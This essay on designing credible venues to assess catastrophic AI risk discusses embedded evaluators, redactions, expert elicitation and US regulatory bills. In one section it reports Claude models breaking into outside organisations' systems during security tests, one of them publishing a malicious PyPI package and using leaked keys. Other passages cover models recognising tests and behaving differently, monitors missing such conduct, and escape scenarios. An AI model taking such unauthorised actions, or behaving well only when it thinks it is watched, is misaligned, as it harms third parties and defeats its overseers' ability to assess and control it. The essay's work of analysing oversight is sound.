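Redactions can remove important evidence from a report even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers catch up. METR had the right to disclose the removal and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Redaction had been a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. METR reported that, apart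 from a few cases noted in the text, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, and the company agreed a separate scope with each. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Its principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

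| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. What employees say is publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then probably test its monitors | METR sets priorities, but only within the agreed run and access |
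| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings |

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short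 of that promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Are these evaluators independent?

The best evidence in favour of these outside evaluators is that they have published things their hosts would rather not publicise. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage work. Anthropic gave METR the full text, so METR could comment on what the public version left out, and it told readers how much Anthropic had removed. Apollo is allowed to explain how OpenAI's redactions, or its refusal to confirm what an employee said, limit the conclusions, and OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. It will also give its unredacted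 findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see them in full.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client could not legally audit it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a legal right to be there.

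The evaluators seem free to reach their own conclusions, but they depend on the companies for what they can examine and for continued access. Their reports of serious problems therefore deserve more trust than their reports of finding none. An evaluator that reports a serious problem risks losing access, whereas one that finds nothing may have examined only what the company allowed.

### What Anthropic found in its own files

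On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional machine and find a hidden piece of text. They had also been told that they had no internet access, but the testing partner had left a connection open by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

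Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each test. The search missed a batch that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic learned of that break-in seven months later, in August, because staff noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for an upcoming outside investigation by METR. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

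Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude had recklessly disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. A venue with only the July report would probably have blamed a badly configured test.

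California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report any of this. The law covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its own developer. Nobody was hurt here, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The victims might have noticed an intruder without ever learning that it was an AI model in a test. Government testers can provide a partial check. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. But as long as most reporting is voluntary, a venue that counts incidents will make the companies that search hardest and publish most look the most dangerous.

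### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model would behave dangerously in 10% of real situations of some kind, but it recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see dangerous behaviour in only about 1% of their tests. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 10%.

The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to real people. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was right to be cautious about what the 30% means, since these models might behave better on the real internet, or might convince themselves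 that it too is simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

A model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting, can show whether it suspects a test, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, and what they do write can mislead. Anthropic tried out new automatic monitors that read this reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Researchers can also change the evidence a model is shown and run it again, examine its internal workings, or check how it behaved in ordinary use. These methods are better, but for the leading companies' models they mostly require records or access that only the developer can give.

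### How quickly findings go out of date

At METR's rate of one doubling every four to seven months, the length of software tasks AI can complete (measured by how long they take a skilled person) would double between 18/7 ≈ 2.6 and 18/4 = 4.5 times during an 18-month academy study. The growth over the study is therefore between

2^2.6 ≈ 6 times and 2^4.5 ≈ 23 times

A committee that began work when models could manage one-hour tasks would publish when they could manage tasks of 6 to 23 hours. During a six-month inquiry like Kemeny's, the length of task they could manage would grow by a factor of roughly 1.8 to 2.8.

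A model that can program for 20 hours is not 20 times as likely to escape control as one that can program for an hour. The trend might also slow, and it was measured on software tasks, which may be a poor guide to other work.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. A finding that something has happened stays true, and an explanation of why training can teach a model to cheat may hold for years. Findings about what models can't do go out of date fastest, and how long they last depends on the margin by which models fall short. Suppose a dangerous project would take an expert 160 hours, and current models can manage projects that would take an expert 16. The gap is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, which would take between 13 and 23 months. By the time an 18-month study reported that models can't do the project, they might already be able to. A committee could reduce this problem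 by publishing the margin with the finding, so that readers could tell when to stop relying on it.

Haste has its own cost. Anthropic blamed the limits of its July analysis partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

### Should the answer be a probability?

Officials usually ask experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that one number mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. But you have definite evidence of only one star among the six sides, and there could be as many as four.

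Lohn would have experts divide their judgment into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). From these he defines

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

The die and two of his invented experts show how much a probability can hide.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
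| Die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The two experts' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, as the median estimates in the 2023 forecasting study did, but they see equally little positive evidence for catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. Lohn says nobody asked the study's participants whether they thought this way, and he does not claim that they did. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

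Forecasters have good reasons to insist on a single probability. It can be scored once the outcome is known, which is how researchers identified the superforecasters. Precision also improves accuracy, at least in short-term forecasts. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues showed, using nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events, that rounding good forecasters' numbers into a few broad categories made them less accurate. Officials also need a probability to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, an official can't decide from a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%.

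Lohn's measures also have technical problems, some of which he concedes. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. His formula for probability looks doubtful in the concerned expert's case. It gives 25% by dividing up the 0.2% that the expert claims to know and ignoring the other 99.8%.

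Still, his complaint about single numbers is fair, and forecasters can address most of it while still using probabilities. Someone who says 25% can also say how much they expect that estimate to change. One forecaster might think a year's research is equally likely to lower it to 5% or raise it to 45%, while another expects to stay near 25% whatever the research finds. The first has told an official that the research is worth paying for, and anyone can check a year later whether the estimate moved.

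## Which designs could credibly assess claims of catastrophic AI risk?

The five kinds of venue and the two scientific panels on AI have performed as follows on the four tests. They handled different disputes, so the judgements can't be used to rank them.

| | Right? | Accepted by the losers? | Acted on? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science court (nearest equivalents) | Mostly. Later studies support the implant and autism findings. | No. Many people still believed that an implant or vaccine had injured them. | Partly. Courts used two of the answers, but an official overruled the aspartame board. | Rarely. The implant panel reported after the largest manufacturer had gone bankrupt. |
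| Blue-ribbon commission | Mostly. The causes found for Three Mile Island and Challenger have held up. | Partly. The agencies conceded, but about 2,000 residents near Three Mile Island sued. | Partly. Governments changed training and hardware but resisted giving up power. | Only for the next accident. Both commissions began work after the damage. |
| National academy | Yes. Later research has overturned none of the four reports examined. | Rarely. Opponents of engineered crops rejected the 2016 report. | Weakly. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars came 31 years after Charney's report. | Sometimes. Most studies take one to two years, but one on climate took seven weeks. |
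| Adversarial collaboration | Unknown for AI. The best crux resolves at the end of 2030. | Partly. Opponents accepted joint results but seldom gave up their theories. | No sign. No government appears to have based a decision on one. | Not yet. The 2023 study took eight weeks, but its questions take years to resolve. |
| Citizens' assembly | Rarely tested. Lay panels mostly chose precautions instead of ruling on facts. | Yes in Cambridge. A leading opponent praised the board's judgement. | Mixed. Cambridge adopted its board's plan, and France weakened or rejected most proposals. | Yes in Cambridge. The city halted the research until the board reported. |
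| Scientific panels on AI | Too early to say. Nothing has yet contradicted their cautious findings. | Untested. Neither gave a probability of catastrophe, so nobody had to concede. | No sign. It is hard to name a decision that either one changed. | Yes so far. The UN panel reported on the OpenAI incident within three months. |

Losing sides rarely accepted the answer, and this was usually a bigger problem than getting the facts right. Cambridge was the clearest exception. It stopped the disputed work first, then found precautions that placed little burden on the universities. A venue for AI would have to deal with companies that are racing one another, and it probably wouldn't have such an easy compromise available.

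### A science court for AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a science court, or any similar formal hearing, on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The nearest ideas concern other problems. An essay in Lawfare suggests that AI companies set up internal courts to decide how their models should interpret vague rules. The American Council on Science and Health's *Science Courts, People, and Prejudices* advises against special tribunals for science in general, calling them a "facile solution".

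A science court still has a reasonable case if it hears only narrow claims. Cross-examination exposed the contaminated laboratory test in the vaccine court, and it might work as well on a company's claim that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model, because an opposing expert with access to the records could find the weak point quickly. Kantrowitz's rule that judges come from neighbouring fields would be easy to follow, since computer security and aviation safety have plenty of suitable people.

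A court could do little to settle the claim that future AI systems might kill everyone. Its judges would hear two coherent arguments but no decisive evidence, and would have to report that the answer is unknown.

### Consensus through NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the International AI Safety Report gathers and summarises research, but no established process helps AI scientists reach agreement. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to provide one. The conference could try a standing working group, a special category for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

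The surveys may be the best part of this plan, because asking the same people the same question repeatedly would show whether experts are converging, which neither international panel has measured. Bommasani also chose modest starting topics, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how a law should define the models it covers. He responds to the objection that AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that opponents can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer.

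The main objection is that the AI industry supplies much of the conference's money, many of its attendees and some of its leaders. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks NeurIPS could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest among reviewers. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but a conference can't easily separate itself from the industry that funds it. He also concedes that a search for consensus tends to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about those outcomes. NeurIPS might therefore do well at settling how to measure a model's abilities but badly at estimating the chance of extinction.

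### A regulator with its own evaluators

Members of the US Congress have proposed three bills that would create a permanent venue. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
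|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release |

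Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, a day after the SAFE AI Act appeared as a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of the three proposals. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, their sponsors will have to start again.

Supporters of a regulator argue that companies can't be left to judge themselves. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other firms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. A regulator could demand the companies' files and, unlike a commission, would remain to check whether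 anyone had followed its advice. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. If that worked, the regulator's findings would stay current for longer.

The weak point is the testing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its tests can't certify a system as safe. A worrying result can also be hard to interpret, because a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The paper describes researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to work backwards from a result that would convince officials, for example from a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people get further towards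 making a bioweapon.

While the tests are this poor, any design must also specify who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that officials would have to show that a model is dangerous. Others, cited in the same review, want developers to show that it is safe, as American law required of aspartame's manufacturer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which is closer to the second approach.

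Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, praised the original FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations that could improve their methods, instead of writing one method into law. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict about ordinary harms, but it is a poor incentive for preventing extinction, because no regulator would survive to revoke the licence.

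Ball (2025) had proposed a milder version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom. Companies could choose whether to seek certification, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

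A technical law can easily end up settling a political question, as the July text does. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking account of the probability and size of each. Verifiers would have to apply that definition, so private experts would be deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits. The aspartame board ran into trouble over a similar judgement.

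The text also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. Scholefield and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power a given ability requires. If the requirement fell by two-thirds a year, then in two years a developer could use about 10²⁵ operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁶, and the law would not cover the new model.

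A less ambitious U.S. bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would use testing mainly to inform legislators. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to oversee AI. That is close to what a venue for settling contested claims does, but the bill would rely on the same immature tests.

### Proposals that combine venues

Some plans already mix these designs. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models, their security and the companies' management. The network could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Landemore and Tang's global assembly would rely on evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given the leading developers until 31 December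 to hire outside safety auditors, so the companies will choose the examiners who carry out a government order.

These plans are mostly about supervising AI. They would produce useful evidence about whether it could cause a catastrophe, but they don't specify who should answer that question.

### Dividing up a claim

Suppose a government wanted to assess the claim that building AI systems much more capable than today's, under present safeguards, carries at least a 1% chance of human extinction by 2050.

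The terms of the claim need to be defined first. "Much more capable" could mean able to finish software tasks 100 times as long as the best model can manage now, which would take roughly two to four years at the rate of progress METR has measured. "Present safeguards" could mean those that the leading companies were using on a stated date. Without such definitions, either side could later reject an unwelcome answer by saying that it addressed a different claim.

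Breaking the route to extinction into steps also helps. The numbers below are invented, but their totals are close to the two groups' medians in the 2023 forecasting study, which were for a slightly broader outcome by 2100. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| The system is able to escape human control | 40% | 90% |
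| It tries to | 10% | 60% |
| People fail to stop it | 25% | 70% |
| Everyone dies by 2050 | 10% | 55% |
| All of these | 0.1% | 20.8% |

Research over the next two years could tell us most about whether a system is able to escape and whether it would try. If the sceptic adopted the concerned expert's estimates for those two steps, the sceptic's total would rise to 1.35%, and the sceptic would have to accept the claim. If the concerned expert adopted the sceptic's estimates instead, the concerned expert's total would fall to about 1.5%, still above the threshold. In either case, their totals would still differ fifteenfold because they disagree about whether people could stop the system and whether everyone would die. Other routes, such as a person using AI to start a pandemic, would need their own chains of estimates.

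The claim therefore mixes four kinds of question, each of which suits a different venue.

| Question | Venue | Judges | Evidence | Deadline | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do current models do, and do the safeguards work? | Inspection with a legal right to records | Evaluators from two outside organisations, with security specialists and statisticians | Internal models, transcripts, trials of the monitors | Three months, repeated twice a year | Findings with margins of error and an expiry date |
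| What will happen by the end of 2028? | Adversarial collaboration | A referee chosen by both sides, and a panel named in advance to rule on outcomes | Agreed tests and written predictions | Three months to agree on questions, two years for results | Probabilities first, then yes or no |
| Would much more capable systems escape and kill everyone? | Structured expert elicitation, run by an academy | Nobody rules; about 30 experts answer separately | Arguments for each step, and results from the inspections and forecasts | Six months, updated yearly | Every estimate, with reasons |
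| How much risk is acceptable? | Several citizens' assemblies, advising a legislature | The legislature | Costs, benefits, and the risks that the law allows elsewhere | Before the experts' estimates appear | A rule that links levels of risk to actions |

The inspectors could first test the company's monitors by planting examples of sabotage among a model's ordinary work and counting how many the company notices. If it caught all of 300 examples, the inspectors could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of sabotage of that kind. A cleverer model might invent other kinds, so the concerned expert should become only somewhat less worried. If the company missed a third of the planted examples, or if the inspectors found records of a model concealing harmful actions during normal use, the sceptic should become more worried.

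The opponents should forecast events to which they assign different probabilities and whose outcomes would change someone's mind. One candidate is whether inspectors will find, by the end of 2028, a model that hid a harmful action from its developer's monitors for at least a week of ordinary work. Before anyone knows the answer, each participant would write down what their estimate of extinction risk would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. A yes should raise the sceptic's estimate substantially, and a no should lower the concerned expert's. If neither estimate would change, the organisers should replace the question.

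No result will arrive in time to settle the long-range part, so only arguments can change minds there. The experts could use McQueen and Müller's template on one step at a time. A sceptic might have to defend the claim that people would stop an escaped system, while a critic looks for ways they could fail. If the critic found one that the sceptic couldn't answer, the sceptic should raise the 25% in the table. If the sceptic answered them all, the concerned expert should lower the 70%. The academy would then publish all the estimates. An official would learn much more from "eighteen of 30 experts put the risk above 1%" than from "the risk cannot be ruled out".

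An assembly should choose what to do at each level of risk, and its decisions should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Its members could learn, for example, that a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Spread over the 24 years to 2050, that chance is about 1 in 2,400 a year, some 400 billion times the limit that Kent derived from British rules on nuclear waste. Members might still accept the risk if they thought advanced AI would cure enough diseases, or that another country would build it anyway. They should make these choices before they see the experts' estimates, because afterwards each side would argue for whichever threshold gave it the decision it wanted.

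### How the combination could fail

Both the industry and its critics would try to influence who sits on these bodies. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. After a backlash from safety advocates, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

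Campaigners have positions to defend as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote in their letter to senators that it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic risks. FAR.AI, a research group that also tests models, signed the letter. People from such groups would make good witnesses, but sceptics would have reason to object to them as judges.

The FRONTIER Act's July text has some protection against capture by industry. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of AI companies and disclose their funding. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers had stayed independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. But the Commerce Secretary would choose the head of the new regulator without Senate confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points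 out, so an administration that wanted a particular answer could appoint someone likely to give it. Settling the parts of a claim separately limits the damage, since someone who captured the inspectors would still not control the experts' estimates or the decision about how much risk is acceptable.

Delay is harder to prevent. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Writing definitions can take even longer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of which ones count.

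The same critique considers a plan in which CAISI must test each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if the testing runs late. An understaffed CAISI would then be unable to stop releases, and a company would gain by being slow to hand over its records. If late testing blocked the release instead, CAISI could stop any model by doing nothing. A fairer rule might pause the deadline whenever CAISI is waiting on the company, and let the company release the model under extra precautions if CAISI is late.

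A joint study with equal numbers on each side can make a lopsided dispute look even. That does no harm when the aim is to find good questions, but the academy should not recruit experts for the elicitation that way. It could instead draw names at random from people who have published on AI, computer security and other relevant subjects, and report each field's answers separately. People would still argue about which fields to include, because specialists in AI safety tend to be more worried than other computer scientists.

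Publishing every estimate guards against false consensus in the full report, but the summary may still suggest one because ministers usually want a single number. The academy could require that any summary giving the median also give the highest and lowest estimates.

Secrecy would weaken the inspections most. Companies have fair reasons to hide details that would help a rival or a criminal, but METR's experience in November shows that redactions can remove most of the best evidence. The July text would set standards for justifying redactions and let state attorneys general request companies' reports. A stronger arrangement would give the full reports to a few legislators with security clearance and publish a list of what was redacted. Even then, outsiders could not check some findings, and many would not accept them on trust.

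Part of the design could still work if the United States or China refused to take part. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that countries need a shared scientific picture before they can act together, as they did on climate change. Individual scientists from both countries could join the forecasting and the elicitation even if their governments stayed away. But inspections need a government's power. Inspectors would learn nothing about Chinese companies' internal models if China refused, and they would lose access to most of the world's leading developers if the United States did.

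If both governments were willing to cooperate but distrusted each other, each could inspect its own companies using the same published method and exchange the results. They could then compare findings without handing over any models. The exchange would not reveal whether a government had lied, so it couldn't support a treaty to pause development, and it might not even persuade the other side's scientists.

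### Could AI systems be the judges?

An AI judge would be fast enough to keep up with the technology, and could read millions of transcripts, which no human panel has time to do. Organisers could also run it hundreds of times, which is impossible with a human jury, changing the order of the witnesses or removing one piece of evidence to see whether the verdict was stable.

A stable verdict can still be wrong, and it would be hard to measure how accurate an AI judge was. Nobody knows the right answers about the danger from future AI, so organisers couldn't score the judge against them. They could check whether it agreed with experts, but the experts disagree with one another.

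Combining many weak judges can help in theory. If 15 judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 79% of the time. But 15 copies of a model would tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

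A model would also be judging systems like itself, perhaps including its own successor, and its developer would have a financial interest in the verdict. Critics who already distrust human evaluators with friends at AI companies would be unlikely to accept a judge built by one of those companies.

AI systems could safely do narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as finding contradictions between a company's public report and its internal records. A government that wanted to use them for more should first measure how well they judge disputes whose answers could not have been in their training data. Forecasts that resolve by the end of 2028 would provide this test if the models' verdicts were recorded now.
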